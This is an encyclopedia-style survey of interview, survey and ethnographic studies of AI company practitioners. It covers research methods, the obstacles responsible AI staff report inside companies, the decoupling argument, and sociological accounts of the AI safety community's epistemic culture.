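# Academic Interview and Ethnographic Studies of AI Industry Practitioners

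## What these studies are and how they are made

Since about 2019, social scientists and computing researchers have interviewed, surveyed and occasionally observed the people who build artificial intelligence inside companies. Most of these studies concern staff responsible for making AI products fair, private or safe, and the engineers and managers they have to persuade. Much of the work appears at computing conferences, though its methods come from sociology and anthropology.

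Outsiders rarely see how AI companies make decisions. Companies publish principles, blog posts and product documentation, but they choose what to announce, and they usually don't disclose who objected before a launch or whether anyone listened. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers still knew relatively little about the daily experience of AI ethics staff or the internal processes companies use to put safeguards into practice. Studies of practitioners are one of the few systematic sources on these subjects. They are systematic in the modest sense that the researchers state whom they asked, what they asked and how they got from the answers to the findings, so readers can judge how much weight to give the findings.

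A *practitioner* is a person employed to build, test, govern or advise on AI systems in a company, as distinct from an academic or a user. *Responsible AI* is company work on fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and harm from AI products. The *AI safety community* is the network of researchers, funders, forums and organizations, inside and outside companies, concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected the community's papers from companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind, nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and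 Krueger, 2026) counted five: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The terms overlap, so a safety researcher at Anthropic is a practitioner at a frontier lab and very likely a member of the AI safety community.

### What each method records

Most of these researchers use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a prepared list of topics but can pursue whatever the participant brings up. Each interview records one person's account of their work, given after the fact to an outsider.

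In a survey, researchers put fixed questions to many people. They can count the answers but can't ask respondents what they meant. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed practitioners anonymously online to find out what they do, then interviewed ten of the respondents to find out why.

In a workshop, researchers give a group a task to work through together. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, split people at a machine-learning conference into 13 groups of four to six and gave each group an imaginary AI company to improve on a whiteboard. The result shows what interested people propose together about an invented case, but little about everyday work at a real firm.

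Ethnographers spend long periods with a group and record what people do as well as what they say. Researchers have done little of this inside AI companies. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers shadowed 15 meetings and working sessions at a partner technology organization during 2023, producing about 22 hours of observation and more than 50 pages of field notes. This is short compared with anthropological fieldwork, which often lasts a year or more, and the researchers call their approach only "ethnographically informed". They had set out to improve the organization's templates, checklists and audit processes, but after watching the meetings and talking with the people in them, they concluded that practitioners' reluctance to engage with such tools at all was the more pressing problem.

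Observation can also be limited to events outside companies. Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, where they learned how the field presents itself and whom to interview.

### One interview study from start to finish

Field and colleagues followed most of the usual steps. They wanted to learn how leading AI researchers imagine AI systems taking over AI research, where those researchers disagree, what risks they see and what rules they would accept. They wrote 14 core questions based on these aims, ranging from what brought the researchers to work on the topic to international treaties. The interviewer gave everyone the same definition of each technical term when it first came up, such as "intelligence explosion" (AI building better AI, ever faster), so that their answers would be about the same thing.

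Researchers normally submit such a plan to an ethics committee, which checks how the study will treat its participants, before they approach anyone. American universities call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB. For the dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), the university's board approved the recruitment scripts, consent form and interview questions in advance. For *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a study of 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, an internal committee also approved the rules for removing identities from transcripts. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023) was likewise approved within the researchers' own organization. Field and colleagues name no committee. They worked within the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains people for AI safety research and paid for the study.

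Recruitment comes next and is usually the hardest part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven by searching for papers on self-improving AI and writing to the authors. Eight came from workshops at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball referral, in which participants suggest further people; the interviewer asked participants especially for people who might disagree with them. *It is currently hodgepodge* instead used a recruitment agency to find 23 practitioners in 10 organizations.

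Who takes part affects what these studies find. Of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But searching for participants with phrases like "intelligence explosion" finds people who already thought the idea worth a paper, including critics. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. There is no way to know whether those who did not take part would have given similar accounts.

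Interviews in the Field study lasted 40 to 60 minutes over video. The interviewer first read a consent script saying that participants could skip any question, were speaking for themselves and not for their employer, and had 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers. Participants agreed by saying "I confirm" on the recording, and software later transcribed the audio. Participants in some other studies were warier of being recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and took written notes in the rest. Four of the 25 people who spoke to Ali and colleagues refused to be recorded because they saw a risk to their position. Written notes lose exact wording, so the quotations in such papers probably come disproportionately from the people who felt safest.

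To turn interviews into findings, a researcher codes the transcripts, attaching a short label (a code) to each passage that makes a recurring point, and then groups related codes into themes. In the Field study, participants in 12 transcripts argued that releasing a powerful model would help the developer's rivals. Those passages got the code "preserving competitive advantage", which was grouped with limited computing power and security as reasons labs might keep their best models to themselves. The first author developed the codes alone, so there were no second reader's labels to check them against. For the charts, the researchers gave the anonymized transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which classified each participant's position.

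Researchers rely partly on judgment to decide when to stop interviewing. Kommiya Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) stopped after 22 interviews for *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* because new conversations brought no new insights, a point known as saturation.

Before publication, researchers mask participants by removing or altering names, employers, roles and other details that could identify them. Field and colleagues replaced names with numbers and employers with categories such as "Frontier AI Company", although an appendix gives one doctoral student's university. Masking needs more care in small fields, where participants are easier to recognize. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, identified them only by letters, and kept the details of organizations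 and projects vague. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, also worried that their 14 interviewees could be recognized, because few people hold such posts.

Field and colleagues also let participants review their quotations. This catches errors and protects people, and it lets nervous participants soften their remarks. They do not report how many did so. Their paper came out in March 2026, only about six months after the last interview. Rakova and colleagues interviewed participants in late 2019 and submitted their paper in October 2020, by which time some participants had left the organizations they had described.

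### The size and shape of the literature

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which reviews 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. They started from 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for abstracts that combined words for empirical research ("interview", "survey"), for companies, and for topics such as fairness, harm, bias and safety. In broader databases, such as Web of Science and PubMed, they read only the first 300 results of each query. Finally, they followed citations backward and forward from every paper they had found until they found no new ones.

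They kept only peer-reviewed papers that studied industry practitioners empirically. This excludes papers that only build or test a tool, case studies without human participants, studies solely of academics, government developers, crowdworkers or users, and work on software ethics in general. It also excludes books and reports from outside academic publishing. All nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, are among the field's leading researchers and have papers of their own that meet the criteria.

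The field grew fast. Deng and colleagues count two papers for 2019, 11 for 2020, 21 for 2022, 37 for 2023, 49 for 2024 and 21 for the first eight months of 2025. They give no number for 2021, but subtracting the other years from their total leaves 20. The papers divide by method as follows, and a paper that used two methods counts under both.

| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
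| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Contextual inquiry, in which a researcher sits with people as they work and asks about what they are doing, is the method in the table closest to observation. Deng and colleagues mention ethnographies among the methods they found but don't say how many there were.

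Academics helped write 87% of the papers, and industry researchers about 20%. American institutions appear on 73 of the 161 papers (45%) and British ones on about 17%. The participants are even more geographically concentrated. 130 papers include people from the United States, 62 include people from Britain or the rest of Europe, and nine include anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning. Deng and colleagues list generative AI, and the frontier labs that build it, among the understudied areas.

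Some of the review's figures for the interview studies are inconsistent. It reports a mean of 27 participants, a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation of 25.79. With that mean and range, the standard deviation can be at most √((27 − 12) × (55 − 27)), or about 20.5, which would require every study to have either 12 or 55 participants. The minimum of 12 also looks wrong, since the corpus includes Kallina and colleagues' study, which has ten interviews.

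The review gives the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38.42% in another. The lower figure equals 73 divided by 190, and 73 is the number of papers with American authors, so that figure probably describes authors rather than participants. The review also counts only two papers for 2019, yet it cites at least four practitioner studies from that year as evidence. These discrepancies are too small to change the broad picture of 106 interview studies against three contextual inquiries, but the review's exact figures are worth checking before quoting.

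### What follows from relying on interviews

The literature mostly records what practitioners say about their work. This is the right evidence for some purposes, because practitioners can describe past closed-door meetings, and motives or fears that an observer would not see. Interviews also let researchers cover more organizations than an ethnographer could observe in person. Rakova and colleagues, for example, covered 19.

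What participants say in interviews is weaker evidence of how often something happens, or of anything they failed to notice or have reason to describe inaccurately. Do-Ngoc and Carmel say that their interviews show how people interpret and justify what they do, but can't show how the systems perform. They asked a participant involved in data-driven trafficking investigations whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, and the participant replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". They suggest that the participant's professional outlook did not readily accommodate the concern. That may be so, but the participant could also have been cautious because of the recorder, and the interview alone can't show which explanation is right.

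The framing of the questions matters too. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in organizational barriers to AI ethics work, and participants described such barriers. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (2024) asked about daily routines and bias without naming responsible AI, and participants often brought up its principles indirectly. Participants may also know the research on their own jobs. In Ali and colleagues' sample, 24 of 25 people had graduate degrees, and many drifted from their own experience into theories about the whole field. The researchers kept track of which statements were experience and which were theory, a precaution worth looking for in any paper of this kind.

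Claims about change over time need the most caution. Deng and colleagues find that practitioners in recent studies show more awareness of responsible AI than those in studies from before 2023. But these are mostly different people answering different questions, and a later group that speaks more fluently about fairness may be doing more about it or may just have learned the vocabulary. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided comparing different people by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They told her that people now took AI ethics more seriously, which is better evidence than most but is still self-reported.

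## What practitioners say obstructs responsible AI work

In these studies, responsible AI staff complain most often that their companies put other work first. This is an *organizational obstacle*, meaning something in how a company divides authority, time, money, information or rewards that keeps employees from doing work they could otherwise do. Technical difficulties, by contrast, would remain under any management. For example, generative models can produce such a range of outputs that practitioners struggle to say what a fair one would be. A third kind of obstacle is lack of individual knowledge. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which people who wanted to use fairness software didn't understand the difference between disparate impact (whether groups get favorable decisions at different rates) and equal opportunity (whether qualified people in each group get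 them at the same rate).

One way to tell technical obstacles from organizational ones is to imagine the same people, with the same skills, working under different rules. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes a practitioner who had to audit a product without access to an interface that matched what customers used, and who wrote scripts to scrape the data. The scripts were technical work, but a manager could have made them unnecessary by granting access.

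Lack of expertise and low priority overlap in many cases, since staff may lack a skill because nobody gave them time to learn it. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of their 161 papers reported a lack of expertise and more than 120 reported low priority for responsible AI, so at least 81 reported both. Many responsible AI staff would probably still need training even if they had all the time and authority they wanted.

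### Volunteers and outside pressure

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the usual starting point, draws on Kenneth Holstein and colleagues' interviews with 35 practitioners and survey of 267. Companies often looked into bias only after outsiders had reported it, and fairness work usually depended on individual advocates. Much of what practitioners wanted was practical, such as tools to guide the collection of training data. Ali and colleagues later criticized studies of this kind for recommending tools and policies without looking closely at the organizations expected to adopt them.

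Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in late 2019 about their organizations. Eleven did responsible AI work in their own time, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models being prepared for deployment. Bad press was among the most common reasons for companies to act. Some participants used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

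Rakova and colleagues sorted the practices participants described into three groups. Prevalent practices came up most often, and emerging practices less often. Aspirational practices were those participants described when interviewers asked them to imagine an ideal future.

| Question for the company | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do we act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before problems become public | Early enough to anticipate risks |
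| How do we measure success? | By revenue, clicks and similar figures | With company-wide measures for responsible AI | By effects on society as well |
| Who is accountable? | Nobody clearly | Several teams, through additions to existing structures | Everyone who works on a product |
| How do we settle conflicts? | Individuals use their own judgment | Rigid incentives discourage people from addressing them | Leaders apply the company's stated values |

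The columns aren't successive stages. In the bottom row, Rakova and colleagues thought the emerging practice led away from what participants wanted, because companies had made their procedures more formal without changing what they rewarded. Rakova and colleagues also rarely give counts, so a reader can't tell how much more common a prevalent practice was than an emerging one. The interviews are now seven years old, and only a few of Rakova's participants described formal reviews before release. By 2023, these reviews were routine at some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied.

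### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Ali and colleagues studied what happens to ethics recommendations once a company has hired staff to make them. Of their 25 interviews, 21 were with people who focused on responsible AI, and they also observed industry workshops and talks during 2022. Most participants found the engineers and product managers they worked with agreeable, but had more trouble with how their companies scheduled, measured and reorganized work.

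Product managers control a project's time and budget, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, so a recommendation that would delay a launch is unlikely to be adopted. Product teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, often after training a model, when there was time for only small corrections. Participants had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, and several thought leaders should require early review.

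Involving responsible AI reviewers at the start of every project may be difficult. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies between July and September 2023 for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. One practitioner, at a large financial company, said that thousands of teams there were working on thousands of models, and that about 80% of the models never went beyond a proof of concept. Reviewers who joined every project at the start would spend most of their time on models that nobody would ever use.

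Metrics also caused trouble. Technology companies set teams numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and often judge employees by them. Ethics staff felt pressure to produce numbers of their own. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that slowing down harmful activity would cost the company less money than failing to do so. He didn't see anyone find such evidence during his internship. Engineers also asked ethics staff whether a model needed to score 80% or 85% on a fairness test, and there was often no answer in the law or the research literature.

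This obstacle is partly technical, because fairness is hard to measure anywhere. It becomes organizational when a company supports only work whose results it can measure. Ahlawat and colleagues add that it is hard to get credit even for a successful intervention, because the harm it prevented is hard to show.

Frequent reorganizations are a problem for ethics staff, who rely heavily on personal relationships because they lack the authority that comes with a job like product manager. An ethics worker who has spent months winning over a team may have to start again when the team changes. Ali and colleagues have less evidence for this obstacle than for the other two. They say several participants raised it, but their main example is the same intern, who had three bosses in three months.

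Instability looks more important in later studies than that one example would suggest. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interviews. One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee, and a volunteer was informally asked to continue some of the work.

### Reviews with limited power over products

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023 who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies. Half of them were at social media companies and half at companies selling mainly to other businesses. The researchers asked separately about the spread of ethics procedures and their effect on products, which earlier studies had tended to treat as a single question, and got rather different answers.

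Companies had made real progress on procedures. At the more advanced ones, a product team had to go through a responsible AI review before release, much like its privacy and security reviews, and document how it had tested the product and what harm the product might do. Some ethics teams had added fairness measures to the software engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw them without asking.

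Effects on products were less certain. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Product teams usually tolerated measurement, which required little of them, but resisted changes that threatened a feature or a release date. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team accepted more caution elsewhere in the system but kept the feature it wanted to sell.

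The reviewers could require essential changes before a release and schedule lesser ones for later versions. Several participants did not want more power than this. They thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should make the decision, because product managers also had to consider cost and usefulness.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company will release. They say ethics staff succeed mainly where their concerns match the company's existing priorities.

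### What wins support inside companies

Wang and colleagues asked instead what had persuaded companies to do more responsible AI work. They grouped the answers under six headings: outside attention, regulation, the company's funding and finances, commercial advantage, culture and individuals, and how easy the work is to do.

All 16 participants mentioned fear of bad press. Several kept lists of other companies' failures to use in meetings. But the same fear can stop companies from acting openly. One participant's employer expected criticism, so it said nothing publicly about its responsible AI work and avoided anything that would make the work visible.

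Regulation, too, can both help and hinder responsible AI work. Nearly all the participants cited it as a reason to act, and one pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company, because the required exchange of documents may reveal embarrassing material. But privacy and discrimination rules can keep staff from collecting the race or gender data they need to measure bias. One participant was wary of doing more than the law required, in case a later law demanded something incompatible.

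Participants said that support for responsible AI work also rises in good economic times and falls in bad ones. The arrival of powerful generative AI made more people aware of the risks, but in many companies it increased enthusiasm for releasing products even more. A few companies that couldn't afford to compete on the largest models saw responsibility as something they could offer instead.

Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study relied on three arguments: that a change was required by law, would improve the product, or would end a public relations crisis. A lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule an unwilling executive. One product manager said that when there was no legal risk and fairness conflicted strongly with product goals, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

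These arguments affect which problems get attention. One participant's team had worked on making AI systems easier to explain to users, then shifted to complying with regulation, and the participant felt that the broader work had suffered. Problems that affect few users are also hard to present as product quality issues. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance from the product team because such content was so small a share of what was on the platform.

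*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) gives the most detailed account of persuasion. It is based on interviews with 22 people who regarded themselves as advocates for responsible AI, 16 of them at the company where two of the researchers work. Only eight of the 22 had such work in their official job descriptions. The paper identifies five challenges and 14 communicative strategies, or ways advocates talked about responsible AI to get something done.

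| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | Speak up when it is relevant; use real or personal examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| They don't see why it matters in this case | Show its business value; point to existing policies; appeal to beliefs they already hold |
| They see advocates as opponents | Offer partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the term "responsible AI"; talk through what could go wrong |
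| Nobody is sure what the risks are | Bring in people with different expertise; put the concern in a short, concrete document |
| Nobody is sure what to do about them | Settle for small improvements; rely on a network of allies |

Advocates of responsible AI often avoid the term. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This probably helps with the immediate task, but it makes the work harder to see. The advocate may get less credit, and an outsider who searched company records for "responsible AI" would miss the work.

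Another advocate in the Duran study told teams that decisions they had already made, such as not running AI on confidential emails, counted as reducing AI risk. This may well make teams more receptive, but it doesn't change the product.

Duran and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, collected the strategies that practitioners remembered and recommended. Neither group compared projects that had tried a strategy with projects that hadn't, so neither can say which strategies work best.

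### The decoupling argument

Ali and colleagues explain their findings with *decoupling*, a term from the sociology of organizations for a gap between an organization's announced policies and its daily practice. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who wrote in 1977 about organizations that adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate. For example, a school principal can announce a reform but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

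Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where employees carry out the policy but it has little to do with the intended result. A company has the first gap if it publishes a fairness checklist that nobody uses, and the second if every team fills in the checklist and then releases the same product it would have released anyway.

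Applied to AI companies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Journalists, regulators and the public press companies to deal with harm from AI, and companies respond with principles, ethics teams and review procedures that outsiders can see.
2. Inside the company, managers still reward employees for launches, revenue and growth in use.
3. Ethics staff therefore have little authority over products and must rely on persuasion.
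4. Whether anyone fixes a problem then depends on who raises it and who listens, and the people who raise problems bear the strain and the risk to their careers.

If this is right, an outsider can learn little about a company's products from the existence of an ethics team. But Ali and colleagues reject a simple charge of "ethics washing" (exaggerating a company's concern for ethics), because their participants were sincere and sometimes succeeded.

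The claim that companies don't reward responsible AI work has the best support, because employees know what counts in their own performance reviews and researchers heard much the same in 2019, 2022 and 2023. An advocate in Duran and colleagues' study said that leaders professed to love responsible AI but left it out of their formal objectives. However, Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which good documentation had become part of how companies judged some practitioners' performance.

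The claim about outside pressure is weaker because it concerns executives' motives, and these researchers mostly interviewed employees below executive level. Wang and colleagues also heard of a chief executive who became interested after attending FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. But the argument doesn't depend on the claim about outside pressure, because a company could set up an ethics team for good reasons and still reward everyone else for speed.

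Authority varies more than the argument implies. One advocate in the Duran study described a review committee that set a minimum standard products had to meet before release. This is close to the veto that participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop had recommended, although they wanted one that no other consideration could overrule.

Practitioners' accounts are good evidence that individuals doing this work feel stress and fear. An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Participants also said that people from marginalized groups felt these pressures more often, and many pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. Advocates in Duran and colleagues' study described repeated refusals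 as draining and personal, and some questioned how long they could continue. The accounts are weaker evidence of damage to careers, since none of these studies compared the promotions or departures of ethics staff with those of their colleagues.

The conclusion about decoupling is the hardest part to establish because it concerns products, and some of the most important witnesses weren't present when product decisions were made. Ahlawat and colleagues asked ethics staff how product teams reached their decisions, and participants often admitted that they knew little about this. They could describe the problems they had found and the measurements they had made, but often not why a product team had accepted or ignored them.

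### More professional roles and testing

Company practice has changed, and this is the main evidence against a bleak reading. According to Deng and colleagues, many participants in the earlier studies had never tested a product for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or because of a public incident. One paper described developers who came across bias "by happenstance". From 2023 on, researchers more often found regular testing procedures, specialist jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Some teams looked for bias in their training data while still deciding what a system should do. Earlier research had found that teams often neglected fairness at that stage.

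Some of this comparison is between different samples of practitioners. In 2024, Oldfield and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that a larger share regarded fairness as important than in Holstein's 2019 survey, but they acknowledged that the two surveys had different designs and respondents. Emmanuelle Vaast (2025) avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 people more than once.

According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast's study found growth in dedicated roles, but practitioners complained that limited resources kept them from doing the work properly and feared it would become a box-ticking exercise. In a study by Smith and colleagues (2025), fairness specialists with established testing procedures likewise said that unreasonable deadlines often kept their evaluations superficial.

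This roughly fits Bromley and Powell's distinction. As companies make reviews compulsory, the gap between policy and practice narrows because employees follow the policy, but the gap between means and ends can stay open. Deng and colleagues mostly place decoupling in the earlier literature, but warn that companies may now be moving toward "symbolic compliance", adopting the required procedures without changing what they release. They compare this to how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found that those employers' compliance structures could become detached from real reform, and that courts still treated such procedures as evidence of diligence.

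About three-quarters of the 161 papers report that responsible AI work has low priority. The count includes any paper that mentions the problem, and many of these papers probably draw on employees of the same few large companies, so the share of companies that neglect the work could be different. Deng and colleagues say that the complaint appears throughout the period, but they don't break the count down by year, so it is unclear whether the problem has become less common.

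Responsible AI work can become more professional and still be a low priority, because priority is relative. A company may triple its responsible AI staff, but the work can still fall behind if the company hires engineers to build AI products at a faster rate. Practitioners in recent studies report large staffing disparities between the two kinds of work.

Deng and colleagues conclude that startups have more trouble supporting responsible AI work than large companies with dedicated teams, but Wang and colleagues say that a startup that isn't currently raising money may have more freedom than one that has to impress investors. Practitioners in Europe showed consistently higher awareness than those elsewhere, and many of them attributed this to EU regulation.

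### Whether the questions produce the answers

A skeptic could explain many of these findings differently. People asked about obstacles will usually name some, and employees in almost any department will say it needs more money and attention. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in barriers. Before recording, Duran and colleagues described tensions to participants as inevitable and productive, then asked for examples of resistance. They also recruited people who called themselves advocates, and a company where responsible AI work went smoothly would presumably have fewer advocates.

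Surveys can have the same problem. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that clients or employers did not implement. An auditor could answer yes after a single rejected recommendation in a whole career, and most financial auditors could probably answer yes too.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing the skeptic's view, because they asked about successes. Ten of their 16 participants still said that responsible AI came second to the product's usefulness or to financial success. This evidence helps but doesn't settle the question, because the interviewer began by explaining that the study aimed to learn how to make companies do more, so participants could guess that the researchers thought companies were doing too little.

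A director at a large technology company, who didn't work on ethics, confirmed to Ali and colleagues that a senior manager there could release AI products without talking to the fairness team. He disagreed with the ethics staff about whether this was a problem, so he had no reason to complain, which makes his account better evidence than theirs. He was irritated when asked whether he had ever consulted the fairness team, and said that he had never needed to, that the company was well managed and that such problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

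Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but the managers weren't ethics staff, who might have a grievance.

The wording of a question may well change how serious a participant says a problem is, but it is less likely to make someone invent details such as having had three bosses in three months or doing a job unpaid in their spare time. So the studies give fairly good evidence that these obstacles exist in a number of companies, but much poorer evidence of how much they matter.

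It's also unclear to what extent these obstacles are specific to responsible AI. Many of Ali and colleagues' participants contrasted their position with that of privacy and security staff, whose checks are more formal, and several of Duran and colleagues' advocates considered responsible AI far behind both fields. Yet Ali and colleagues cite research showing that privacy and security also rely on individual employees who champion them within software teams. Some of the burden may therefore fall on anyone whose work slows down a release. Researchers could test this by asking security and responsible AI staff at the same company the same questions, which none of these studies did.

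## Ethnographies of the AI safety community

The responsible AI staff in these interview studies struggled mostly with their own companies. Safety researchers at frontier labs usually also belong to a network that extends far beyond their employer, with its own forums, funders and reading lists. A few researchers have tried to describe this network and how its members decide what to believe about AI.

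### Epistemic communities and epistemic cultures

The standard definition of *epistemic community* comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's 1992 work on how experts influence governments. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a policy area. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging claims, and practices for addressing a common set of problems, but they can have different professions and employers. Haas applied the idea to the experts who pressed governments to protect the ozone layer.

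An *epistemic culture* is the shared habits, tools and standards by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. In *Epistemic cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used fieldwork in laboratories to compare high-energy physics with molecular biology. The physicists put enormous effort into understanding their detectors' errors. When an experiment failed, the molecular biologists more often varied the procedure and tried again without working out exactly what had gone wrong. Both approaches were respectable science, but the two groups had different ideas of what a careful researcher does.

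A company's culture comes largely from its managers, products and rules for promotion. Employees leave most of it behind when they change jobs, but they can take an epistemic culture with them. A safety researcher who moves from Anthropic to a nonprofit gets a new boss and new targets but may keep reading the same forum and trusting the same kinds of argument. One company can also contain several epistemic cultures, such as those of its lawyers and its machine-learning engineers.

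### The four sites

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, applies both terms to AI safety. Two of those colleagues, Archana Ahlawat and Amy Winecoff, also worked on *Minimum Viable Ethics*, the interview study of ethics staff at eight companies.

Ahmed explained the study's origins to Justin Hendrix (2024) on the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting people from a small, close-knit group that worried about superhuman AI. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving such people large sums through a foundation, the FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. The fund dissolved after his company went bankrupt that year. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would still matter if the community disappeared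 by 2023, but the community grew.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. Its members were interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). The community keeps itself going, they say, because recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examine this at four "sites", which are activities more than places. In outline, each site does both jobs:

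| Site | How it builds the community | How it produces knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Newcomers find company and jobs | Members publish and discuss ideas quickly, without peer review |
| AI forecasting | Near dates make the work feel urgent | Forecasters put dates and probabilities on advanced AI |
| AI safety research | Members can make a career of it | Researchers write papers on making models safer |
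| Prize competitions | Money attracts outsiders | Sponsors pay for answers to questions they choose |

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI) and follows debates on the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums after work. Ahmed and colleagues say real people follow a similar path.

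The evidence for recruitment is good but limited. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that her team had started with the FTX Future Fund and 80,000 Hours, a careers site that grew out of effective altruism. The site ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglect, and advertises jobs at organizations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. So the student's path existed, but it is harder to tell from a job board how many people took it and how many of them would have worked on AI risk anyway.

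*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) lists three estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. The median was 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 on the prediction market Manifold, but 2047 in a much larger survey of AI researchers. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of human-level AI, but people who use forecasting sites may also be more inclined to expect it soon. Ahmed told Overthink in 2024 that she was curious what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time was up, which will be between 2027 and 2029.

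Ahmed has since studied the research site in more detail with another group. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. They started with 576 papers that cited four influential ones and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Most of the 94 never defined "values" and used people's preferences as a stand-in. The researchers had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss what values are, and they added a question about this to their scoring sheet only after finding so few definitions on a first reading.

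The sampling partly explains the result about preferences. All four starting papers helped establish the practice of training models on human preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too. The sampling is a weaker explanation for the lack of definitions.

Prizes are the clearest example of a funder choosing the question. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates about AI. Offering to pay critics is odd for a closed community, but the fund would also have decided which criticisms were convincing.

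### Whether the parts reinforce each other

This evidence shows that the four sites exist and that many of the same people and organizations appear at them. Testing the causal claim that the sites reinforce each other would require following people over several years to see whether research written by one group of recruits brought in the next.

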